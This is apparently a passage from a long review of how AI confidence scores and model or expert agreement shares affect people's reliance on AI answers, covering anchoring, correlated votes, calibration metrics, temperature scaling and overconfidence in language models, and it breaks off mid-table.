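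In the dating experiment, higher scores changed people's belief in individual predictions without changing their stated trust in the model. In additional results, Rechkemmer and Yin found that among people whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 cases, the level of the scores accounted for about 11% of the variation in belief and almost none of the variation in stated trust. A person can accept that an answer marked 90% is probably right and still doubt the system that produced it, so these responses aren't necessarily inconsistent.

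Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues found in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that stated trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. Their participants managed a simulated bread shop and could take an AI tool's advice on how many loaves to order. When demand varied widely from day to day, people followed the advice in 48.3% of rounds and rated their trust at 3.82 out of 7. When demand was steadier, they followed it less often (37.5%) but rated their trust higher (4.82). Unpredictable demand may have made people less sure of their own orders while also making good advice look wrong afterwards. The tool didn't show confidence scores, but the result is a reason not to rely on a questionnaire to predict how people will use them.

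### Whether decisions improve

Greater reliance improves decisions only if the system is right more often than the person. Let h be the person's accuracy alone, a the system's accuracy, and s the share of disagreements in which the person switches. If people are no more likely to switch when the system is right than when it is wrong, then

$$\text{final accuracy} = h + s\,(a-h)$$

Switching to the system's answer either corrects a mistake, replaces a right answer with a wrong one, or swaps one wrong answer for another. The share of cases where only the system is right, minus the share where only the person is right, equals a − h, the system's accuracy minus the person's.

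In the income experiment, Zhang and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy from showing confidence scores, which is not surprising. Participants were right 65% of the time alone, and the model was right 75% of the time. If scores raised switching to the model's answer from 40% to 50% of disagreements, final accuracy would rise by just one percentage point. With 36 people in each group and 40 cases per person, chance alone would typically produce a difference of nearly two points.

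People who saw scores switched to the model's answer more often when the model was more likely to be right. This didn't help much because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants. When the score was high, participants usually agreed with the model already, so they had few answers to correct. They were right to doubt the model when the score was low, but their own answers were no better. The model was more accurate than the participants in every confidence band, so their best strategy was to follow it every time, whatever the score.

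Confidence scores could improve accuracy more if people were better than the system on the cases where it is unsure. Suppose the model was right 55% of the time in the lowest of the five bands, and the participants were right 65% of the time. Someone who kept their own answers in that band and followed the model in the others would gain ten percentage points on a fifth of the cases, or two points overall. Zhang and colleagues hoped that knowing about marital status would give some participants this kind of advantage. It didn't, perhaps because the model could infer nearly as much from the other attributes.

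Accuracy did improve in the photograph experiment, where people who saw probabilities chose the right label 57% of the time, compared with 52% for people who saw only the ranked list. Participants had more to gain from following the system here, because they were right only 36% of the time before they saw any suggestions, whereas the AI's top suggestion was right 59% of the time. The improvement was also larger for plants (seven points), which people knew less about, than for animals (four points).

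The probabilities may have persuaded more people to choose the AI's top suggestion without helping them recognise its mistakes. Consistent with this explanation, the group shown probabilities came close to the AI's accuracy but didn't exceed it, and its members' results varied less than those of the other group. Anyone who had chosen the top suggestion every time would have done slightly better than the average person in either group.

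Other comparisons also don't show a benefit from confidence scores. The clinicians were correct about 74% of the time whether or not they saw probabilities. The trivia teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% on their own to 81.7% with AI help, but every team had the scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from them.

### Anchoring and the order of display

An answer or number that people see early can pull their later judgements towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Rechkemmer and Yin think this may explain why scores affected belief so much more than behaviour. Their participants saw a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the prediction was right, and soon afterwards had to estimate the same chance on the same scale. Some may have stayed close to the number they had just seen without much thought. If so, part of the increase in belief came from the way the researchers asked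 the question.

People can also anchor on a system's answer. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied people who were training a model to predict incomes. The model selected the cases where its predictions were least certain, and participants labelled them. Some participants saw only the details of each case, some also saw the model's prediction, and some saw both along with a chart of the features behind the prediction. Ghai and colleagues list anchoring on the model's judgement among the drawbacks of giving explanations. Anchoring is especially serious in this setting because participants are meant to correct the model on the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. The experiment didn't include confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether a low score would have weakened the effect.

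Asking for the user's own answer before showing the system's can reduce anchoring, and the income, dating, photograph and trivia experiments all did this. Researchers also need that first answer to calculate a switch percentage, since otherwise they can't tell whether a user changed their mind or agreed with the system from the start.

However, people can become anchored to their own first answers instead. In the photograph experiment, people's confidence before they saw the suggestions correlated strongly with their confidence afterwards (0.72). In 31 cases in the trivia tournaments, a team's first answer was wrong, one AI system gave the same answer and the other gave the right one. The teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these cases. Rechkemmer and Yin point out that people who answer first may also judge a model by how often it agrees with them.

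Chatbots and many other products show their answer straight away, and the user may never form a separate one, so the switch percentages from these experiments may not apply to them. Reliance could be higher, because the user has no first answer to defend, and a score might then matter either less or more. The clinicians' experiment was closer to this situation, because they saw the system's diagnosis before giving their own. They had to enter a diagnosis only if they disagreed, so agreeing took less effort, which could have kept agreement steady whatever the probabilities were.

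The hidden-prediction groups in the income experiment help separate the effect of the score from that of the prediction. These participants saw "correct 9 times out of 10" but not the model's prediction, so the prediction couldn't anchor them. They still handed more cases to the model when the score was high, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the score mattered less to them than to people who could see the prediction.

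## Percentages of models or experts who agree

Instead of a confidence score, some systems show the percentage of models or people that agree with an answer. In the income case, the display might read "Over $50,000 (90% agree)". This could mean that nine of ten models gave that answer, that nine of ten human experts gave it after reading this person's record, or that nine of ten experts approve of the system in general.

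Developers often train several models for one task and combine them into an ensemble. The models may differ only in their random starting points or the part of the training data they used. If nine of them give the same answer, that is evidence that the prediction doesn't depend much on such differences. It could still be wrong if flaws in the data led the models to make the same mistake.

Experts' votes on a case are evidence about that case if each expert examined it. They also indicate how hard the case is, because a skin photograph that one in ten dermatologists reads differently may be ambiguous. Experts' general approval of a system is evidence of its overall quality if they know its record. But the same approval rate, such as 90%, would appear beside every answer, so it can't help a user decide which answers to check. Like confidence scores, these percentages don't explain the prediction.

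### Why a vote share is not the chance of being right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and ten voters who are each right with probability p. If their errors are independent, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by p/(1 − p), and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. The odds that an answer with nine votes out of ten is right are then

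$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{9-1}$$

This gives a 99.9% chance that the answer is right if voters are right 70% of the time, 96% if they are right 60% of the time, and 50% if they are only guessing. The display would read "90% agree" in all three cases.

When voters share errors, the chance is usually lower than this calculation suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Kohli calculates that they would have been right on about 99.98% if their errors had been independent.

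Agreement was still useful, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one model disagreed. Some of the unanimous "errors" may be reasonable readings of questions on which the annotators disagreed.

### The effective number of votes

Shared errors make a group of voters equivalent to a smaller independent group. Let r be the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if one voter's errors are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they always err together. If n voters all have the same error rate, and every pair has the same r, then the share of them who are wrong on a case has variance

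$$\frac{v}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

where v is the variance for a single voter. For m independent voters the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten votes with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent votes. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

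Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured r for language models that judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The table shows their results with Kohli's:

| Voters | Number | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each asked in two ways (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
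| One leading model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and the five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Models from different companies still made correlated errors. The three leading models were each right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as models with independent errors would have.

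The effective number doesn't measure accuracy. A majority of those three models was right on 93.3% of cases, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven, which had a much higher effective number.

The assumption that every pair has the same correlation is never quite true. In Kohli's group, r ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs, although a method without this assumption gave almost the same effective number. A bigger problem is that an average can hide a few voters who fail together. Hossain and colleagues created this situation by changing the reference answers so that a biased subgroup supported more and more wrong replies. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though strong majorities became less reliable.

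Human voters also share errors, but perhaps less than language models do. Kohli estimates that ten annotators count as roughly four to six independent ones. The annotators were not specialists, and experts who learned from the same textbooks may share more errors. Abels and Lenaerts compared groups of people with groups of language models in *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025). Their measure of error similarity, which is 0 for unrelated errors and at most 1, averaged 0.39 for people and 0.86 for models. Majority voting raised accuracy from 55% to 61% for people and from 61% to 65% for models. A 90% vote share from people may therefore contain more independent evidence than one from language models, even if each person is less accurate.

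### When one voter changes sides

With ten voters, a vote share can only move in steps of ten points. Suppose nine of ten models predict "over $50,000", but one of the nine gives it a probability of only 50.5%. If an extra hour of work lowers that to 49.5%, the model's prediction flips and the displayed share drops from 90% to 80%. The average of the ten models' probabilities would fall by just 0.1 points if the others stayed the same. Models trained on similar data are likely to be near 50% on the same cases, so several predictions could flip together.

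A vote share can also stay the same when the models' confidence changes a lot. If all ten models' confidence in "over $50,000" fell from 90% to 77%, the vote share would still be 100%.

Ten models are a small sample. If a developer picked them at random from a large set of similar models and nine gave the same answer, the 95% interval for agreement in the whole set would run from about 56% to nearly 100%.

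### How people respond to agreement among models

People expect a group of models to be more accurate than a single model. In *Wisdom Of The Algorithmic Crowd*, Xue, Puntoni and Mellers asked 91 people to imagine predicting whether it would rain on their wedding day. Participants rated the average prediction of ten "AI experts" as more accurate than the prediction of one chosen at random. In another study, 89 people considering their risk of heart disease rated the average of ten AI experts above both a single AI expert and a single human expert. Xue and colleagues later reported thirteen experiments in all, in which describing an ensemble as a collection of models also increased people's preference for it and their willingness to buy.

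This belief is often correct, since averaging cancels random errors. But in a study of 799 people, participants gave the wrong reason for it. They thought groups of models reduce bias, meaning errors in a consistent direction, rather than random error. Averaging does not remove a bias that models share from training on the same data. These experiments described ensembles to participants but did not show them how many models agreed on a particular case.

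Elahi (2023) studied agreement on particular cases in *A User-Centric Exploration of Transparency, Explanations, and Trust*. Participants assessed cars and then saw predictions from one model or an ensemble of five. Elahi reports that the level of agreement within the ensemble significantly influenced participants' behaviour, while explanations had little effect on trust.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, give detailed figures. They had 260 people predict incomes, reoffending or the outcomes of speed dates. Each person answered 50 questions alone, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. The AIs were decision trees that were each right 70% of the time. When a participant disagreed with the majority of a five-AI panel, the switch percentage depended heavily on how large that majority was:

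| Task | 5 of 5 agree | 4 of 5 agree | 3 of 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than split ones. But people also followed unanimous panels that were wrong. In the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 20% of the time when all five AIs were wrong, compared with 68% when the AIs were wrong by three votes to two.

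The table compares different cases, so it can't show the effect of changing one vote on the same case. Seeing more AIs did not detectably raise overall reliance. In the income task, people switched in 54% of disagreements with a single AI and 60% with a panel of five. As with confidence scores, agreement seems to affect which answers people follow more than how often they follow the system.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI model judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not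 indicate accuracy.

Showing people that the separate verdicts agreed made them follow the combined verdict more often. They followed correct verdicts 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% without this information, and wrong verdicts 75.0% of the time, compared with 62.5%. The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain because they come from only eight cars. Showing disagreement had almost no effect. Participants made slightly better decisions when they saw agreement, but only because the AI was usually right.

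The participants had some reason to rely on agreement. It often indicates accuracy, as it did in Kohli's results, and they received no feedback that could have shown them that it didn't here. But the experiment shows that displaying agreement can increase reliance even when the agreement is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### Support from human experts

There is much less evidence about human experts. In *User Trust Towards an AI-Assisted Healthcare Decision Support System* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 20 university students decided whether to accept a simulated system's advice on medication doses. Medical experts supported the advice, opposed it or gave no opinion.

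| Expert opinion | Advice accepted | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 96% | 5.79 |
| None | 76% | 5.19 |
| Opposition | 64% | 5.04 |

Support clearly raised both trust and reliance. The differences between opposition and no opinion were not statistically significant, but with only 20 people, that is weak evidence of no effect. Tao and colleagues don't report whether people accepted good advice more often than bad advice, so the extra reliance may not have been appropriate.

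The students saw whether experts supported the advice, but not what percentage did. None of these experiments showed users how many human experts had given the same answer on a case, or what percentage approved of a system in general. Their findings about degrees of agreement therefore come only from AI models and may not apply to human experts, whom people might trust more or consider more independent.

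### Whether users treat votes as independent

None of these experiments directly measured whether participants thought the votes were independent, but there are signs that some did. One of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants wrote that after repeated disagreement from the AIs, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." The trees that produced those votes were all built from the same 500 training cases. In the used-car experiment, people treated two verdicts as confirmation, though both came from a single model. Mishra and colleagues also cite a psychology experiment in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after the researchers told them that only independent support should count.

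Some displays encourage this mistake. Xue and colleagues told participants in the rain study that each AI expert could make an "independent prediction", which gave them good reason to assume independence. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*, Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues propose presenting several models as "many simultaneous expert advisors", starting with closely related models. Most people would expect ten expert advisers to have formed their views separately, but the predictions of ten near-copies of one model are not independent.

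However, making the models look more like separate people may not worsen the problem. In a second experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three AIs faces, names and a conversational style, and the 88 people who saw them switched about as often as people who saw the plain version.

Users may be able to allow for shared errors if the display describes how the models were trained. Xue and colleagues found that people seem to recognise that diverse training data helps to reduce bias, but "9 of 10 models agree" includes no information about training data. A track record would be more useful. For Kohli's models, the display could read "When all nine agree, they are right about 91% of the time" instead of "100% agree", and users wouldn't have to guess how independent the models are. But the 91% is itself a confidence score, so it would need checking on new questions.

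## When a confidence score is calibrated

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether its 90% score was accurate, because the answer is simply right or wrong. Calibration therefore concerns many cases at once: among those given a score of c, a fraction c must be right. In symbols, the condition that Guo and colleagues use is

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{score} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

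No real system is perfectly calibrated. Scores take many different values, such as 0.897 and 0.904, so few cases share the same score. Researchers therefore group cases with similar scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, with each bin b weighted by its share of the n cases:

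$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions. It gives 600 answers a score of 90%, and 480 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 400 a score of 60%, and 260 of them (65%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$$

This figure doesn't show that the high scores were too high and the low scores too low. It also depends on how the answers are divided into bins. With all 1,000 answers in one bin, the average score would be 78% and the accuracy 74%, so the error would be only 0.04.

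The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A wrong answer with a score of 90% adds 0.81 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.01. The average for these 1,000 answers is 0.194. A lower average is better, and a system that gave every answer a score of 50% would always get 0.25.

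A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The system in the example gets 0.59, which is not much better than random.

The table compares its scores with two alternatives for the same 1,000 answers:

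| Scores shown | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 600 answers, 60% for 400 | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| 80% for the same 600, 65% for the same 400 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |
| 74% for every answer | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |

A low calibration error is not enough to make a confidence score useful. Showing 74% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, since 740 of the 1,000 answers are right, but it can't help a user decide which answers to doubt. It also gets a slightly better Brier score than the original scores, although those separated stronger answers from weaker ones.

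In a less obvious example, Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and tested a score that depended only on how hard the question was. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, both good results. Users could tell from such a score that a question was hard, but two contradictory answers to the same question would get the same score.

### Which individuals are similar

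The meaning of a calibrated score for one person depends on which group of cases the score refers to. Suppose the income model gives 1,000 people a score of 90% and is right about 900 of them. The sentence "Correct 9 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one" is then true if "similar" means "given the same score".

Now suppose that 200 of those people are self-employed. The model is right about 140 of them (70%) and about 760 of the other 800 (95%). A self-employed manager belongs to both the group of 1,000 and the group of 200, so "9 times out of 10" and "7 times out of 10" are both accurate. The second is more useful if the user knows that the manager is self-employed. A check on all 1,000 people would find no calibration error, because the scores are too high for the self-employed and too low for everyone else, and these errors cancel out.

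Narrower groups seem more relevant to the individual, but they contain fewer people. The data may include only three self-employed, married, 50-year-old managers, too few to tell whether the model is right 70% or 95% of the time. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within five points takes roughly 250 cases. Philosophers call the choice of group the reference class problem and have no agreed solution. A sensible compromise is to check groups that are large enough to measure and that there is some reason to think differ.

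A model can be overconfident on one type of question and underconfident on another, and a single calibration figure for the whole test would not show this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions of four types. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of well-known books, meaning that its scores were well above its accuracy. It was slightly underconfident about questions it had no way of answering, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

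The way researchers choose questions can also make models appear overconfident. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 expert-written questions, and by August 2025 no listed model had answered more than about 25% correctly. Calibration errors ranged from 34 to 89 points on a variant of the measure that gives extra weight to large gaps. Scale AI treats such errors as strong evidence that the models make things up.

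Questions were included in the set only if several leading models got them wrong. If someone kept only the questions that a perfectly calibrated system got wrong, none of the answers it gave with 90% confidence would be right. This effect is strongest for the models used to select the questions, but newer models often make the same mistakes. The results show that confidence scores can be far too high on very hard questions, but not how far off they are on ordinary ones.

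### Temperature scaling

Concern about overconfident neural networks grew after Guo and colleagues compared older and newer designs in 2017. On a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, an older five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.05. A newer 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was about 0.17 because its confidence scores were much higher than its accuracy.

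Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability. Even after a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training result by raising its confidence. Its accuracy on new photographs doesn't rise to match. They found that larger networks had higher calibration errors, as expected if this explanation is right, but they don't claim to have proved the cause.

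Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose T using cases with known answers that they didn't use to train the network. They pick the value that gives the correct answers the highest average log probability. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence score. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes.

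In the income example, the margin of 2.2 gave a score of 90%. With T = 1.5, the margin becomes 2.2/1.5, or about 1.47, and the score falls to 81%. The score for the record with one extra hour of work falls from 77% to 69%. Both scores are lower, but the small edit still lowers the score by 12 points.

Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from about 0.17 to 0.01. It did better than several more complicated methods, including one that raised the error to 0.25 because it had too many parameters for the available data. This suggests that the network's scores were too high by a similar factor throughout. The result applies to new photographs of the same kind as those used to choose T.

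### When the data change

The income model learned from 1994 data. Many more Americans now earn over $50,000, partly because of inflation, so predictions of "under $50,000" that were right 90% of the time in 1994 would be wrong much more often today. The model would still give them a score of 90%, because nothing in a person's record indicates the year.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration holds up under many kinds of change. They blurred and distorted photographs in 16 ways at five strengths. For a system that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced some of the categories in the data with random ones, which roughly imitates categories appearing and disappearing over time. The table gives the ECE that the worst quarter of the altered datasets exceeded:

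| Data | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisement clicks | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still helped with the photographs, but it left errors of 0.13 to 0.18, far higher than on unaltered data. On the advertisement data it was slightly worse than doing nothing. A value of T that corrects the scores on the original data won't necessarily suit data on which the system makes more or different mistakes. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks worked best for photographs, perhaps because the networks' predictions differ more on unfamiliar images, which lowers the average.

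A classifier that can only choose among the classes it was trained on is always wrong about inputs from any other class, however high its score. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Among predictions with scores of at least 90%, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

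Deliberately altering the inputs can also make scores miscalibrated. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) did this in *Calibration Attacks* without changing the predicted classes.

### Language models after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then give it further training, called post-training, so that it follows instructions and answers helpfully. Post-training usually makes models more accurate, but it can seriously damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. These are the averages over the six:

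| Version of the model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 68% | 0.06 |
| After post-training, plain text format | 72% | 0.19 |
| After post-training, chat format | 73% | 0.22 |

These errors are calculated from the probabilities of all four options, including those the model didn't choose, so they aren't directly comparable with errors from studies that score only the chosen answer. The rows can still be compared fairly with each other, and calibration got worse for all six models. One explanation cited is that the automatic graders used in post-training tend to score confident replies higher, whether or not they are right.

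The chat format can also inflate confidence scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each post-trained model the same answer either as its own earlier message or as a message from the user, then obtained a confidence score. Scores averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on the scoring method. A developer could therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining by presenting the model's answer as a user message.

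Training for reasoning can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, made overconfidence worse. The models tested already had an ECE above 0.3 on mathematics before this training.

### Measurements of leading models in 2026

Brier scores varied a great deal among the leading companies' models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, but the Brier score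 also rewards accuracy, and this model was underconfident on all four types of question.

A model that often fails can also be well calibrated if its confidence scores are low. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 got only 41% of one set of proof tasks right, but its average calibration error of 0.13 was among the three lowest.

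In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked newer models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a score of at least 90%. The scores averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Scores this close together are of little use for choosing which answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range. It gave 97 answers a score of at least 90%. Those scores averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of the answers were right. It gave another 20 answers scores in the eighties, but only 65% of those were right.

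When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5 became slightly overconfident in its highest-scoring answers. Their confidence scores averaged 93.5%, but only 88.9% of the answers were right. These results come from few questions, and the true gaps are probably smaller because the automatic grader rejected some right answers over details such as date formats.

The largest gap between confidence and accuracy appeared in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate the chance for each. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they differ from scores attached to finished answers. On 87 suitable problems, the forecasts averaged 62%, but the model solved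 nine (10%), with computer-checked proofs. Selecting problems with high forecasts favours overestimates, which may explain part of the gap.

The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than giving every problem 50%. Giving every problem 10% would have scored 0.093 and been almost perfectly calibrated on this set, but it couldn't have helped a mathematician choose where to start. The model's forecasts could have helped, because they tended to be higher for the problems it solved (AUROC 0.71). The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes.

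### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration works well when scores are consistently too high or too low and there are enough similar cases with known outcomes. If answers with a score of 90% are right 80% of the time, the system can show 80% instead. Khaitan and colleagues' results suggest replacing forecasts in the fifties with about 5% and those in the eighties with perhaps 40%, though the second figure is based on only eight problems. A mathematician would then see that most attempts were likely to fail but still know which problems to try first.

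A correction that uses only the score can't separate cases that have the same score. In the earlier example, it would change 90% to 80% for all 600 answers without identifying the 120 that are wrong. It also wouldn't help the self-employed manager, because 90% is already correct across the whole group of 1,000. A developer could fix this by correcting the scores separately, to 70% for self-employed people and 95% for everyone else. This would also improve the ranking, since it uses a fact about the person that the original score didn't properly account for. But it requires enough known outcomes for each group, and someone has to think to check that group.

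Known outcomes can be expensive to collect. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) chooses T without human labels, using the same model's predictions from before post-training, which are usually better calibrated. The correction can only be as good as those earlier predictions, so developers would still need some known outcomes from their own data to test it.

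Further training can do more than recalibration because it can change which answers get high scores. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that reinforcement learning for calibration works poorly if a model almost always states similar confidence, because it rarely tries other values and so learns little about them. Before reinforcement learning, they trained models on examples covering the whole range of scores. Across 16 sets of mathematics and reasoning questions, this reduced calibration errors and made the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed about the same.

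## How users respond to miscalibrated scores

People who see a miscalibrated score usually don't know that it is miscalibrated. They may follow answers whose scores are too high and ignore answers whose scores are too low. They may also learn from experience that answers a particular system scores at 90% are right about 70% of the time. Experiments have found both responses, and which one occurs seems to depend mainly on whether people find out which answers were right.

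### High confidence in wrong answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers made the advice right for 10 of the puzzles. This was still better than most participants could do alone, since people in a pilot study had got only about 26% right.

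The researchers called a label "calibrated" if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and "miscalibrated" if it was low on right advice or high on wrong advice. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels, and the other five had medium labels.

| Measure | "Calibrated" labels | "Miscalibrated" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
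| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Appropriate reliance here is the share of cases in which the person responded well to the advice. A case counts if the person's final answer was right despite wrong advice, or if they corrected a wrong first answer after right advice. If the person and the AI were both right from the start, the case counts only if the person became more confident, and if both were wrong, only if the person became less confident.

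Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice. Conservatism bias is the tendency to reject its right advice. Fregosi and colleagues measure each as a ratio of odds:

$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{\text{odds of giving up a right answer after wrong advice}}{\text{odds of keeping it}}$$

$$\text{conservatism bias} = \frac{\text{odds of staying wrong after right advice}}{\text{odds of correcting the answer}}$$

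A ratio of 1 means that good and bad responses were equally common, so the automation bias of 0.46 doesn't mean that people followed wrong advice 46% of the time. Even with "miscalibrated" labels, people whose first answer was right usually kept it when the advice was wrong. Conservatism was the larger problem, as people whose first answer was wrong mostly failed to correct it when right advice had a low-confidence label.

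These results show less about calibration than the names of the two groups suggest. Calibration is a property of a set of cases, but Fregosi and colleagues coded each case separately. A perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it scores at 90%, and under this coding each of those errors would count as "miscalibrated". A system could avoid such cases altogether only by identifying exactly which of its answers were wrong. The coding comes closer to measuring how well the labels separate right answers from wrong ones.

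The coding also makes some of the comparisons circular. Only wrong advice can produce automation bias, and wrong advice is coded as "miscalibrated" when it has a high-confidence label. The reported automation bias is therefore the same for "miscalibrated" and high-confidence advice (0.46), and the same for "calibrated" and low-confidence advice (0.14). Someone who always followed high-confidence advice and always ignored low-confidence advice would gain only in the "calibrated" cases and lose only in the "miscalibrated" ones. So the experiment mainly confirms that people follow confident advice more than unconfident advice, and shows how much harm this does when the confidence is misplaced.

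Everyone in the experiment saw the same mixture of accurate and misleading labels. A high or low label matched the quality of the advice in only 8 of 15 cases, so the labels were barely informative. Because no group worked without labels, we can't tell whether the misleading ones were worse than none. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

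Participants rated advice as slightly more useful when its confidence labels were "calibrated" (2.21 on a four-point scale) than when they were not (2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match. However, participants rated high-confidence advice as much more useful (2.48) than low-confidence advice (1.87), so a small difference in how many high-confidence labels each group contained could also explain the result.

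### Scores that are too high or too low throughout

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested miscalibration of a whole system by showing three groups different confidence scores. The 126 participants chose which of three cities each photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence scores averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

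| Average score | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from advice | Noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
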